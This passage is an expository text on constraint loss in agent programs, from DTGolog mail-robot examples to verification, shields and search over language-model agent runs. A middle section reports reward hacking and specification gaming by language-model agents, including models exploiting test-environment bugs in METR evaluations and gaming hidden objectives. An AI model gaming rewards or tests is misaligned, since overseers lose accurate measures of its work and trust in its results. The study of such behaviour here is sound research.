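Deleting a choice can raise the value of the policy DTGolog returns, because DTGolog doesn't always return the completion with the highest value. In the earlier hallway example, it chose Y, which could finish the program, over X, which could not, and so returned a policy worth 6 instead of one worth 11. If the programmer deletes Y, DTGolog has to take X and returns the policy worth 11. The best completion was worth 11 before the deletion too, so the inequality still holds.

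The same inequality helps explain a problem with the option-critic, a method that learns options from the reward alone. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, reports that the learned options tend to shrink to a single step, or one option ends up being used for the whole task. The method's inventors said this happens because basic actions are enough to solve any MDP. Training on the final reward alone therefore does not favor longer options, and the inventors had to add a penalty for switching between options.

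### Two neighbours and one trip

Boutilier and colleagues point out that their delivery program never considers serving two people in nearby offices on one trip. They don't calculate what this costs, but the example with Ray and Craig is small enough to do so. Suppose that the two offices are one minute apart, that the robot can carry both bundles, and that anyone who is out stays out for the whole round. The robot can then reach Ray at minute 5 and Craig at minute 6:

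0.8 × 25 + 0.9 × 17 = 20 + 15.3 = 35.3

The best completion of the program has a value of 31.25, so the constraint loss is 4.05, or about 11% of the optimal value. Visiting Craig first on the shared trip would give a value of 34.95.

If the offices are d minutes apart, the loss is 4.5 − 0.45d. It is zero at ten minutes, when walking between the offices takes as long as going back to the mailroom and out again. It is also zero if the robot can carry only one item at a time, in which case, as Boutilier and colleagues note, the program allows optimal behaviour.

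With more neighbours, the loss grows quickly. Suppose that several people have offices in a row, one minute apart, that all of them are in, and that each person's mail is worth 30 − t until it becomes worthless at minute 30:

| People | Value with separate trips | Value with one shared trip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 49 | 18% |
| 3 | 45 | 72 | 38% |
| 5 | 45 | 115 | 61% |

With separate trips, the fourth person's mail is already worthless when it arrives.

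Boutilier and colleagues reply that the program may still be good enough, since the planner can solve the restricted problem much faster. Whether this holds depends on how many points the robot loses while it plans. It loses 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 points for each minute it waits in the mailroom, so a freer program is worse for Ray and Craig if it needs more than 3.24 extra minutes of planning. If the robot can plan overnight, it loses no points by waiting, and the reply holds only if the freer search wouldn't finish by morning.

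The reply is also weaker if a small change to the program recovers most of the loss. With five people, separate trips can be made in 120 orders. If the programmer lets one particular pair of neighbours share a trip, there are 168 possibilities, and if any two people may share, there are 960. Planning for five people took six minutes. If planning time grew in proportion to the number of possibilities, it would rise to about 8.4 minutes with the one pair and to 48 minutes if any two people could share.

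For a robot that learns, the trade-off changes over time. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, restate a result by Fruit and Lazaric about *regret*, the total reward that a learner misses compared with an optimal policy. If an agent can choose only among given options, its regret after T steps is

regret = regret from learning to choose among the options + T × (V* − V_options)

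Here V* and V_options are the best achievable values per step, without and with the restriction to the options. The agent incurs the constraint loss at every step, however well it has learned. Suppose a mail robot limited to separate trips misses 50 points while it learns, and a freer robot misses 455. With a constraint loss of 4.05 points per round, the limited robot is ahead for the first 100 rounds and behind after that.

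Matthews and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the dungeon game NetHack. Their agent's controller sets goals for a lower-level policy, such as exploring the map or finding food. In an older method, the controller had to pick one goal at a time, while theirs can mix several. The new method learned more slowly at first, overtook the other methods after about 5 billion steps, and was still ahead at 40 billion. The researchers think better exploration explains the gain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the loss caused by the one-goal limit.

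### Committing to a subtask for too long

A program can also fix too much by making the robot finish whatever it has started. Dietterich (2000) tested this with a "fickle taxi" in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. Once the taxi has moved one square from the pick-up point, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. A taxi that has to complete each subtask responds to the change too late.

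After about 40,000 steps, the hierarchical learner found the best policy its hierarchy allowed. Ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but went on to find an optimal policy. Dietterich also tried relaxing the hierarchy during training. At first, the taxi could take up to 500 steps before it had to reconsider its choices, and he gradually reduced this limit to one. With this change, the hierarchical learner reached optimal performance too.

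Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split the loss from such commitment into two parts. In their grid example, every step costs one point, so a value of −12 means that the agent needs 12 steps on average:

| | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Choices optimised for finishing subtasks | −12 | −11 |
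| Choices optimised for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

Letting the agent reconsider saves only one step if it keeps its old choices. Optimising those choices for the new freedom saves three more. A programmer who adds choice points should therefore have the planner compute a new policy, because the old one was the best only under the old restrictions. The −14 results from the opposite mistake, where an agent chooses as if it could change its mind later and then can't.

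Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering choices at every step does no harm if the hierarchy has two levels and the choices were optimal before such reconsideration was allowed. In deeper hierarchies it can worsen results, because lower levels may optimize their own rewards.

### When no completion can run

So far, the robot could always carry out its program, even if the result was poor. A change in the world can make the program impossible to carry out. Suppose the delivery program assumes that the robot starts each round in the mailroom, and somebody moves its charger into the corridor, one minute away. The first action of deliverTo is to pick up mail, which the robot can do only in the mailroom, so it can't carry out deliverTo from the corridor.

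BestDo tries Ray and then Craig, and the precondition fails both times. It returns a policy containing only Stop, with the reward for the present situation and a success probability of 0. An optimal policy would first make the one-minute trip to the mailroom, losing only 1.25 points to the delay, and earn a total of 34.05. The robot gets none of this because the program doesn't allow the trip.

The failure is harder to notice if it comes later in the program. Suppose the fixed program is "deliverTo(Ray); deliverTo(Craig)" and building work has closed the way to Craig's office. BestDo returns a policy that serves Ray, picks up Craig's mail and then stops. Its success probability is 0 but its value is 20, so someone who looked only at the value might not suspect a problem. The original Golog would return no plan, because it accepts only runs that reach the end of the program.

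If the program leaves the order open, DTGolog's rule compares values, because every branch has a success probability of 0. The robot should then earn what it can from Ray before it gets stuck. But the published code's gap, described earlier, affects this comparison, so the interpreter may return no policy.

A robot in this position needs fallback instructions. The programmer could write "delivery program OR go to the charger", but the planner would then choose between the two even when the delivery program could succeed, and the robot would stay at the charger whenever the deliveries had negative value. To make the charger a last resort, separate software can plan with the delivery program first and use the fallback only if the probability of success is 0.

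The fallback could also be a short search through all feasible actions to find a situation where the program can start. In the charger example, setting off for the mailroom and arriving there are enough. Such a search is practical if the way back is short, since Boutilier and colleagues could search everything up to seven steps ahead in about a minute.

*Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks* (Winder, Milani and colleagues, 2019) describes a hierarchy of subtasks with a built-in way to recover from failure. Each subtask has one condition for success and another for failure. When a subtask fails, control returns to the task that called it, which makes a new plan from the subtasks available to it. If that task has no useful alternative, control passes further up. This works only if some level of the hierarchy allows a way around the obstacle.

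It also depends on recognising the failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an upper level may choose a goal that the lower-level controller can't reach, especially in an unfamiliar situation. No precondition fails then, so the designer needs another signal of failure, such as a time limit.

### When extra skills slow learning

Badly chosen structure can do harm even if it excludes nothing. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) studies agents that have *skills*, or ready-made courses of action, in addition to their basic actions. As with the options described earlier, adding skills causes no constraint loss but may slow learning.

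Their simplest skill is a *macroaction*, a fixed sequence such as "up, up, right" that the agent carries out whatever situation it is in. They consider environments where every action has a certain effect and only reaching the goal earns a reward. They measure how hard it is to learn from experience as

learning difficulty = number of actions × average length of the shortest solution

where each skill counts as one action. With four basic actions and an average solution of 12 steps, the difficulty is 48. Two macroactions increase the number of actions to six, so they help only if they shorten the average solution to less than eight steps.

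A useful macroaction is easy to find in one test environment, a grid where the agent always starts in the same corner and must reach another corner 13 steps away. A macroaction for the whole route reduces the difficulty from 4 actions × 13 steps = 52 to 5 actions × 1 step = 5. In a scrambled puzzle, where each starting position needs a different solution, a fixed sequence may shorten only a few solutions, but it gives the agent another action to consider at every step of every solution.

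An unhelpful macroaction also makes the first success harder to find. An agent that chooses at random among four actions finds a particular five-step solution on average once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. Adding the macroaction as a fifth choice reduces this to once in 5⁵ = 3,125.

Li and colleagues distinguish such environments by their *incompressibility*, which is low if the solutions have patterns that skills can exploit and close to 1 if they look like random sequences. They prove that every set of macroactions increases the learning difficulty if incompressibility is close enough to 1 and no sequence of actions solves two different starting positions. They also construct environments where every set makes exploration harder. Skills that adapt their actions to the state can avoid this because one skill can solve many positions.

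The first theorem's condition is strict. With three basic actions, as in the paper's small Rubik's cube, it requires an incompressibility of at least 0.98, and the cube's is 0.81. The theorem therefore proves that macroactions hurt in some environments, but it doesn't settle whether they hurt on the cube.

The researchers also tried 31 sets of macroactions in each of four environments, with four learning algorithms. Even the best set helped less in environments with higher incompressibility. In the grid, the experience the agent needed varied by seven orders of magnitude between sets, because some sets made a randomly exploring agent drift towards the goal and others made it drift away.

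With more flexible skills learned by a computer, the agent needed less than 0.001% of the original experience in the grid, but 73% on the cube. The researchers counted any failure to improve as no change, so this last test couldn't have revealed harm.

Whether a missing skill is worse than a useless one depends on whether the agent can learn other behaviour. In *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent that could use only the given skills did slightly worse with a useless extra skill and much worse without a useful one. For two methods that could also learn new behaviour, the useless skill did more harm than the lack of a useful one.

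### Hierarchies with their designers' mistakes

Winder and colleagues warn that hand-built hierarchies encode their designers' preconceptions, and their own work provides an example. In a simulated task called Cleanup, a robot pushes and pulls coloured blocks into rooms of the same colour. The researchers first divided the task into moving to a block and moving the block to a room. The robot took significantly more steps to learn with this hierarchy than with ordinary Q-learning, which has no hierarchy.

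They also used software that derives a hierarchy from demonstrations. It found no subtasks in Cleanup and returned a flat list of basic actions, which still worked better than the experts' design. After studying both results, the researchers wrote a second version, which learned fastest. It kept illegal moves out of the robot's plans and added a subtask for turning to face a block.

All the designs usually ended up needing about the same number of steps per task, so the first one mainly slowed learning. The hierarchical robot also learned a model and planned with it, so comparing it with Q-learning does not test the hierarchy alone.

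In a taxi task with one passenger, a hierarchy derived from demonstrations needed less experience than one written by experts. With several passengers, it did worse than the experts' hierarchy because its top level handled drop-offs along with everything else. A designer who had tested only the one-passenger task would have chosen the wrong hierarchy for several passengers.

### Estimating the loss

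Constraint loss can be measured directly by planning twice on a small problem, once with the program and once with all feasible actions allowed, and subtracting the values. But the planning horizon must be long enough to include the behaviour that the program excludes. The unconstrained search by Boutilier and colleagues reached only seven steps, and delivering mail to both Ray and Craig on a shared trip takes eight: picking up two bundles (two actions), setting off, arriving, giving Ray his mail, setting off again, arriving at Craig's office and giving Craig his mail. With a horizon of seven, both searches would find a single delivery worth 20 points, and the loss would appear to be zero.

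On larger problems, a designer can compare the program with a looser one. If a version that permits shared trips is worth 35.3, the original loses at least 4.05, even if nobody knows the optimal value. *Decision Making in Uncertain Real-World Domains Using DT-Golog* explores a related use of DTGolog, in which each candidate design combines a program with a reward function. To estimate constraint loss, the designer has to use the same reward function for every program.

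We can find an upper bound on the loss by solving a simpler problem that is at least as favourable to the robot as the real one. If the robot could reach both men at minute 5, it would earn 20 + 15.75 = 35.75. No real policy can do better, so the program loses at most 4.5. The actual loss of 4.05 is close to this bound because the offices are close together. If they were ten minutes apart, the loss would be zero, but the bound would still be 4.5.

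A designer can also look for single steps that would improve on the program's policy. Dietterich uses a standard MDP theorem: if a policy isn't optimal, then in at least one state a different next action would be better, even if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. However, the program may never lead to that state. A robot that picks up Craig's mail along with Ray's gains nothing if it then returns to the mailroom between deliveries as usual. Changing a single step helps only when the robot is at Ray's office with Craig's mail on board. A robot that follows the delivery program is never in that situation, so records of its past rounds wouldn't include it.

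All these estimates depend on which actions the model includes. If the model has no action for picking up a second bundle, even a search over every policy finds nothing better than 31.25, and the calculated loss is zero.

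## What goes wrong when the program leaves too much open?

An extra choice can't lower the value of the best completion if the planner's model and reward are correct, but it can make the robot's behaviour worse if either is wrong. A program is *under-constrained* if it allows behaviour that its designer would not want. The planner picks that behaviour whenever it calculates that the behaviour has the highest value.

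An error in the model makes the robot earn less reward than the planner calculated. An error in the reward function is harder to notice, because the robot can earn all the reward the planner calculated while doing something nobody wanted.

### A second visit to Ray

Suppose the programmer loosens the one-attempt guard in the example with Ray and Craig, so that the robot may try Ray twice. The robot goes to Ray first, finds at minute 5 that he is out, and is back in the mailroom at minute 10.

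The model gives Ray a probability of 0.8 at every attempt, whatever happened before. BestDo therefore compares these two plans:

- Ray again, then Craig: 0.8 × 15 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 12 + 6.75 = 18.75
- Craig, then Ray again: 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 11.25 + 4 = 15.25

It sends the robot straight back to Ray. But someone who is out now is often still out ten minutes later. If Ray is away all day, the second visit earns nothing and Craig gets his mail at minute 25 instead of minute 15. The real expected value of the rest of the round is then 6.75, compared with 11.25 under the original guard.

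We can also compare whole rounds. Suppose that Ray is away all day on 20% of days and in all day on the others:

| Program | Value the planner calculates | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per person | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| Second attempt allowed for Ray | 32.75 | 30.35 |

The looser program appears to gain 1.5 points per round but actually loses 0.9. A designer who checked the 0.8 against records of first visits would find it correct. The error is in assuming that the second visit is independent of the first. That assumption does no harm under the original guard because the planner never uses it there. The guard included knowledge about absences that the model lacked.

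With no limit on attempts, the error can lose much more reward. Suppose Ray's mail is worth 30 − t/10, the example reward given by Boutilier and colleagues, and Craig's is worth 20 − t/20. If the planner looks far enough ahead, its best policy is to return to Ray after every failure until his mail is almost worthless. On a day when Ray is away, the robot visits his empty office 29 times and reaches Craig at minute 295, when Craig's mail is worth 5.25 instead of the 19.25 it was worth at minute 15. The model gives five failures in a row a probability of 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A person would have concluded long before then that Ray was away, but replanning with the same 0.8 probability gives the same result each time.

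### Correcting the model or the guard

The designer could put the missing knowledge into the model. Suppose Ray is away all day on 10% of days, and on the others he is in at each visit with probability 8/9. The first visit still succeeds 80% of the time. After a failed visit, there is a 50% chance that he is away for the day, so a second visit succeeds with probability 0.5 × 8/9, or about 0.44. If the state records the failed visit and the model uses this lower probability, going back to Ray at once is worth 13.42 and going to Craig first is worth 13.47, so the planner goes to Craig first without any guard.

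As with the first visit, going to Ray before Craig is better only if the probability of finding Ray in is above 0.45. If attempts were independent, the original guard would lose 7.5 points on each round that began with a failed visit.

A guard that instead allowed a second visit to Ray only after the robot had tried everyone else would avoid most of this conflict. The rest of the round would then be worth at least 11.25 even if Ray is away all day, and more if he might have come back. The designer can tell that this is better than one attempt per person without knowing how likely a second visit is to succeed, as long as the robot has nothing else to do.

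Leaving more choices open makes model errors more harmful because the planner selects the completion with the highest estimated value. Suppose a program has one completion, worth 30, and the model values it correctly. The designer then adds ten completions worth 28 each, and the model has an independent 10% chance of overvaluing each one by 3 points. The chance that it overvalues at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In those cases, the planner selects a completion estimated at 31 but worth 28, instead of the original one worth 30.

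### When the reward is wrong

Now suppose the model is right but the reward depends on recipients pressing a button. A receptionist sits one minute from the mailroom and will press it whatever she is handed. If the program allows any action at any time, and the robot can offer mail to anyone, the best policy is to hand her both bundles at minute 1, so neither Ray nor Craig gets his mail. This earns 29 + 19.5 = 48.5 points, compared with 31.25 for the usual round.

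This is *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as taking undesired actions that score highly on the evaluation function. Workers can do something similar when a contract pays for a measurable result but leaves out part of what the employer wants.

The delivery program prevents this gaming, even if its designers never thought of the receptionist. Its deliverTo procedure makes the robot offer Ray's mail only at Ray's office, where a button press almost always means that he has it. A crude reward may therefore work well enough with a narrow program but fail badly if someone later loosens the program.

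A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for the designer's real objective. It is unhackable if raising the proxy never lowers the real objective. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking by AI systems that write software, reports that Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that almost no proxy is unhackable. So a designer who can't find a perfect reward should consider which policies the planner can choose from when it maximises an imperfect one.

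Records of reward look normal in this case, because the receptionist presses the button exactly as the planner predicted. When the robot returned to Ray's empty office, it earned less than the planner had calculated, and a designer could have noticed the gap. To detect this problem, the designer needs a separate measure of what she wanted, such as asking Ray whether he got his mail.

### Recent evidence from language models

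The clearest recent evidence comes from language models, many of which learn by reinforcement and then work with few restrictions on their actions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses small text-based worlds where the model sees one reward and the researchers record a hidden one for safety. In several of these worlds, leading models scored highly on the visible reward but failed the hidden objective, without any training on the tasks. In one world, the model earned a high hidden reward because it had misunderstood its surroundings.

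Further reinforcement learning didn't correct the behaviour in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They were competent enough to find a rewarding but unsafe strategy early, and they settled on it before they had tried the safe one. Prompting them to explore more didn't solve this, and neither did giving them longer histories. An agent whose program ruled out the unsafe strategy would have avoided this problem, but somebody would have had to identify that strategy first.

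*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested leading models in eight other environments, and all of them gamed their specifications. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially raised the rate of gaming, and common countermeasures applied when the model is in use did not eliminate it. *SpecBench* cites a similar result by Thaman (2026), in which reinforcement learning after the main training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. It also cites Gabor and colleagues (2025), who found that language models acting as judges recognised reward hacking in programming tasks better than held-back tests did.

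Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts:

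| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

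These experiments show that specification gaming is common when capable systems have a score to maximise and many ways to raise it. They don't compare tight and loose control programs, so we can't infer from them how much gaming a partial program would prevent.

### Proving that every completion is acceptable

A designer worried about what a program allows could try to prove that all its completions have some property. Claßen and Zarrieß developed a method for this in *Decidable Verification of Decision-Theoretic GOLOG*. The designer states the property in a temporal logic (a formal language for how facts change over time) that can express limits on probability or expected reward. A statement such as "the probability of this is at least 0.95" counts as true only if it holds under every policy that the program allows.

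For example, the property "Craig gets his mail within the first two trips with probability at least 0.9" holds for every completion of the original delivery program, because the robot always tries Craig on its first or second trip. If the program lets the robot try Ray twice, one completion goes back to Ray whenever he is out. Under that completion, Craig gets his mail within two trips with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the property fails. The designer learns this before the robot moves, without knowing which completion the planner will prefer.

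A proof about every completion also remains valid if the rewards change and the planner chooses a different completion. But a program can fail this check because of a completion that the planner would never choose. The designer can then check only the policy that the planner returned, which is itself a program with no choices left, and repeat the check whenever the policy changes.

Claßen and Zarrieß's own example is a warehouse robot that moves a box containing a fragile vase from one shelf to another. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot drops the box. The program repeats the move until the unbroken vase is on the second shelf. The designer asks whether this happens with probability at least 0.95:

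| Attempts allowed | With bubble wrap in the box | Without bubble wrap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, so no | 0.9, so no |
| 2 | 0.99, so yes | 0.9, so no |
| 3 | 0.999, so yes | 0.9, so no |

Without bubble wrap, the first drop breaks the vase and further attempts are useless. The description of the starting situation doesn't specify whether the box contains bubble wrap, so the method checks both cases and finds that the property isn't guaranteed, however many attempts the robot has. This is useful to a designer who had considered only the case with bubble wrap.

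But the 0.99 comes from 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, which assumes the attempts are independent, the same assumption made about the second visit to Ray. If the robot dropped the box because its gripper is worn, the second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. A proof based on a model with this kind of error can give false assurance even if every step is correct.

The method also can't handle every program, because the problem is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. To make it decidable, Claßen and Zarrieß restrict the logic used to describe the world, how effects can depend on one another, and the actions in the program. Their method then groups the infinitely many possible situations into finitely many classes. The result is an ordinary finite MDP, which existing model-checking software can examine.

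### Computing a completion that follows a rule

Instead of checking all completions, a computer can search for one that satisfies a given rule. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, describe a way to do this for Golog programs. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a temporal logic for histories that end. The better guard for Ray could look like this, in readable form:

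```
always:
    if the robot has found Ray out,
    then it does not set off for Ray again
         until it has tried Craig
```

Fritz and McIlraith's travel planner used similar formulas for customers' preferences, but it dropped any preference it could not satisfy. Hofmann and Claßen require a policy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. They divide the program's actions between the robot and the environment, and the environment may take several actions in a row. The robot can choose among its own actions but cannot prevent the environment's.

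The method treats this as a game. Each position records the relevant facts about the world, the part of the program still to run and the part of the formula still to satisfy. The algorithm starts from a set of positions where the program may end and the formula is satisfied, then works backwards, adding positions from which the robot can force the game into the set. If the set eventually includes every starting position, the robot has a policy that works. The algorithm tries different sets of end positions until it finds one that succeeds or has tried them all.

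This problem is also undecidable in general. Hofmann and Claßen guarantee an answer under three conditions:

- The descriptions use a logic with at most two variables, with operators for counting.
- The rules for which objects an action affects contain no circular dependencies. For example, which objects break may depend on which box they are in, but then which objects move between boxes must not depend on which are broken.
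- The program names its actions and their arguments explicitly. A choice of argument must therefore come from a finite list.

The world may still contain an unlimited number of objects, such as the unknown contents of a box. According to Hofmann and Claßen, dropping any one of the three conditions makes even the simpler problem of verification undecidable. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs* (2014), Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about their restrictions on programs that run forever.

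A guarantee that the algorithm will finish says little about how long it takes. Hofmann and Claßen tested it on an ordinary laptop processor, with one robot that collects dirty dishes and another that moves boxes between two shelves:

| Task | Computing time |
|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 dish | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 room, 2 dishes | 155.4 seconds |
| 1 room, 3 dishes | Unfinished after 2 hours |
| 3 rooms, 1 dish | 1,885.7 seconds |
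| 1 box | 11.8 seconds |
| 2 boxes | 13,328.9 seconds |
| 3 boxes | Unfinished after 4 hours |

Adding the second box raised the time from 12 seconds to 3.7 hours, partly because the method considers the boxes in every possible order, even though the order makes no difference to this task. Mail rounds with five people are currently far too large for the method, unless the designer checks a simpler rule on a smaller model.

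Requiring a guarantee also changes which rules are useful. No policy can guarantee that Ray gets his mail, because he may be out, so the designer has to require something the robot can control, such as an attempt to deliver it. A guarantee can also reduce reward. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) describes a car that may get a flat tyre on any road. It can reach its destination by two roads, with no spare tyre at the stop between them, or by four roads, with a spare at every stop.

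Suppose that arriving earns 10 points, each road driven subtracts 1, and a tyre goes flat on 10% of drives. The short route has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1.9 = 7.1 points, and the long one 6. A planner that maximises expected reward therefore takes the short route, which leaves the car stranded one time in ten, while a method that has to guarantee arrival takes the long one.

### Blocking actions during learning

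Learning agents need protection earlier, while they are still trying out bad choices. A *shield*, a separate piece of software, provides this by blocking unsafe actions. It uses a safety rule and a model of the actions relevant to that rule. The model doesn't need to cover rewards or anything else the agent has yet to learn.

A good shield has to look ahead. Suppose a rule says the robot's battery must never run out away from the mailroom charger, and the robot has eight minutes of charge left. It can make the five-minute trip to Ray without breaking this rule, but then it can't get back. To find such cases in advance, a computer starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot within the remaining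 set, so it blocks any trip to Ray that begins with less than ten minutes of charge.

A guard applies at one place in a program, whereas a shield checks every action, whichever program or learning method produced it. But a shield may block safe actions. If the model allows for a crowded corridor making the journey take up to seven minutes each way, the shield requires fourteen minutes of charge even at night, when the corridor is empty. If the model leaves out the crowd, the shield sometimes allows a journey that the robot doesn't have enough charge to finish.

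Some rules concern the order of events, and the designer may prefer to encourage compliance without blocking any actions. A *restraining bolt* does this with its own sensors and a temporal-logic formula. It tracks how much of the formula the agent has satisfied, passes this information to the agent, and gives an extra reward for satisfying the formula. The agent then learns to earn this reward as well as its original one.

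Suppose the formula requires the agent to visit Craig before Ray. Going to Ray first is normally worth 3.5 points more, so the agent will learn to ignore the rule unless the restraining bolt's bonus exceeds 3.5. Even with a larger bonus, the agent will break the rule during training, so a restraining bolt is unsuitable for rules that the agent must never break. The agent may also find an unwanted way to earn the bonus, as with any reward.

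### Where the guarantees stop

Verification and synthesis usually work with high-level actions such as "go to Ray's office", while other software controls the wheels. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that a strategy guaranteed to work in the high-level model has a detailed version that also works, provided that the robot can always complete the high-level actions in the detailed model. A trip may end at the office or in the hallway, as long as the high-level model includes both outcomes. The guarantee does not apply if the robot can also get stuck in a lift and the high-level model leaves this out.

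The facts in the two models have to correspond as well. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes a delivery company whose high-level model forbids one route for priority shipments. In the detailed model, a shipment has priority if it is express or the weather is bad, and priority shipments cannot go through one stop on that route. If the designer had defined priority by express service alone, the high-level planner could send a non-express shipment along that route in bad weather, and the detailed model would contain no way to carry out the plan.

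Even if the models match perfectly, the designer can't write rules about anything they both leave out. The designer of the mail robot might want a rule that nobody but Ray ever receives his mail. If the models record only whether somebody pressed the button, she can't write this rule, and no proof, synthesis method or shield can guarantee it. She would first have to add a fact for who took the mail and give the robot some way to recognise Ray.

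## What changes when a language model makes the choices?

DTGolog and the learners described earlier choose from lists that a programmer wrote, such as the people who have mail waiting. A *language model*, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write text and code, can choose even when nobody has prepared a list. It can also use information that the planner's world model leaves out. If Ray has left a "back at eleven" note on his door, a language model can take the note into account when choosing whom to visit next. DTGolog can do so only if the programmer foresaw such notes and included them in the world model.

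### Who decides the next step?

Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025), in *ENCOMPASS*, distinguish two styles of agent. In a *program-in-control* agent, ordinary code fixes the workflow and calls the language model for particular subtasks. In a *model-in-control* agent, the language model decides the whole sequence of operations. A program-in-control version of the mail robot might look like this:

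```
while someone has mail waiting and the robot has not yet tried them:
    ask the language model to choose p from the people who qualify
    deliverTo(p)
```

In a version controlled by a language model, the model would receive the instruction "deliver the mail" and a set of tools such as "pick up mail" and "go to office". It would pick a tool, receive the result, pick the next one, and decide when the round was finished.

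Programmers call the code around a language model a *harness*, and many researchers call much the same thing a *scaffold*. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines a harness as everything in an agent except the model, including the loop, the tools and the safety controls. A model-in-control agent also has a harness, but it fixes little about the order of the work. The two styles therefore lie on the same scale as the earlier programs that left no choices open and those that left every choice open.

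### Samples instead of a full list

BestDo could still handle the program above, since the list of people who qualify is short. A language model, unlike BestDo, returns a name without calculating the expected reward of every completion, so its choice isn't guaranteed to have the highest value. It also doesn't supply a success probability.

The program still provides some protection. If the language model names Ray a second time, the guard rejects the answer and the program can query the model again. A proof that every completion has a given property also still holds if the model can choose only among continuations the program allows.

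Other choices have no list of options. A request to translate Java code into Python has countless possible answers, so a program can only ask the model several times and compare the samples. If 5% of the model's answers are good enough, there is a 44% chance that 16 samples contain no good answer, and it takes 59 samples to bring that chance below 5%.

Sampling also changes how the agent deals with chance. BestDo averages over the outcomes of an uncertain action because the robot has to accept whatever happens. A program that samples from a language model can repeat the call and keep the best result. For example, one way of writing a piece of code might produce a version worth 10 in one attempt out of ten and a worthless version otherwise, while a second way always produces a version worth 5. BestDo would value them at 1 and 5 and pick the second. But a program that tries the first way 20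 times and keeps the best version has an 88% chance of getting one worth 10.

Making many attempts at once and keeping the one that succeeds is sensible for drafts of code, since a program can throw the others away, but it would be a mistake for deliveries, because the robot can't make 20 simultaneous trips to Ray's office and keep only the one that found him in.

### Searching over the runs of a program

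EnCompass is a framework in the programming language Python for searches of this kind. The programmer writes a normal workflow and adds two instructions. The first, branchpoint(), goes before an unreliable operation, usually a call to a language model. The second, record_score(), gives a number for how well the run is going. A simplified translation program looks like this in readable form:

```
for each function in the Java file:
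    branchpoint
    ask the language model to translate the function
    record_score(whether the translation compiles)
    branchpoint
    run the tests
    record_score(the test result)
```

At a branchpoint, EnCompass saves the position in the program and the values of all its variables, much as Parr and Russell combined a machine state with a world state. The search algorithm picks a saved state, copies it and runs the program from there to the next branchpoint. Because the language model's answers vary, two copies of the same state can lead to different results. The search looks for the finished run with the highest final score.

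Li and colleagues call this *probabilistic angelic nondeterminism*. The programmer writes as if the language model always gave a good answer, and the search looks for a run in which it did.

The programmer can switch between search algorithms by changing a few settings. *Global best-of-N* runs the whole program N times and keeps the best run. *Local best-of-N* makes N attempts at each step and continues from the best one. Suppose a program translates a file of ten functions, one per step, each attempt at a function is right with probability 0.8, and the tests catch every mistake. A single run gets everything right 11% of the time. Global best-of-16 raises this to 84% but needs 160 translations, while local best-of-3 reaches 92% with 30.

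Local search does badly when a result looks good at first but causes trouble later. A layout for the Python file may pass its own check but make the remaining functions hard to translate, just as the nearest door may be the wrong way out of a room when the office is on the other side. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several partial runs. At each step it extends all of them, usually in several ways, and keeps the best few results. Local best-of-N is the extreme case that keeps only one partial run, and global best-of-N is the opposite extreme, which keeps N runs that never branch again.

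All of this depends on the computer being able to copy the situation. The translation agent's branches would have overwritten one another's files, so the researchers kept them separate with Git, a system for storing versions of files. Git can't confine the effects of an email to one branch once the agent has sent it.

### The code-translation study

The main test of EnCompass was an agent that translates a collection of Java files into Python, one file at a time. For each file, the language model writes an outline and then translates each Java method (a function that belongs to a class). The model also writes test inputs and code to run both versions on them, and the program compares the outputs. The agent makes five kinds of call to the language model, and the researchers put a branchpoint before each.

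They first used a 622-line repository, the solution to a homework exercise from an MIT course, and ran each strategy five times. They measured *self-validation*, the percentage of test inputs on which the Python and Java outputs matched, averaged over the translated methods. A method counted as zero if any part of the validation failed.

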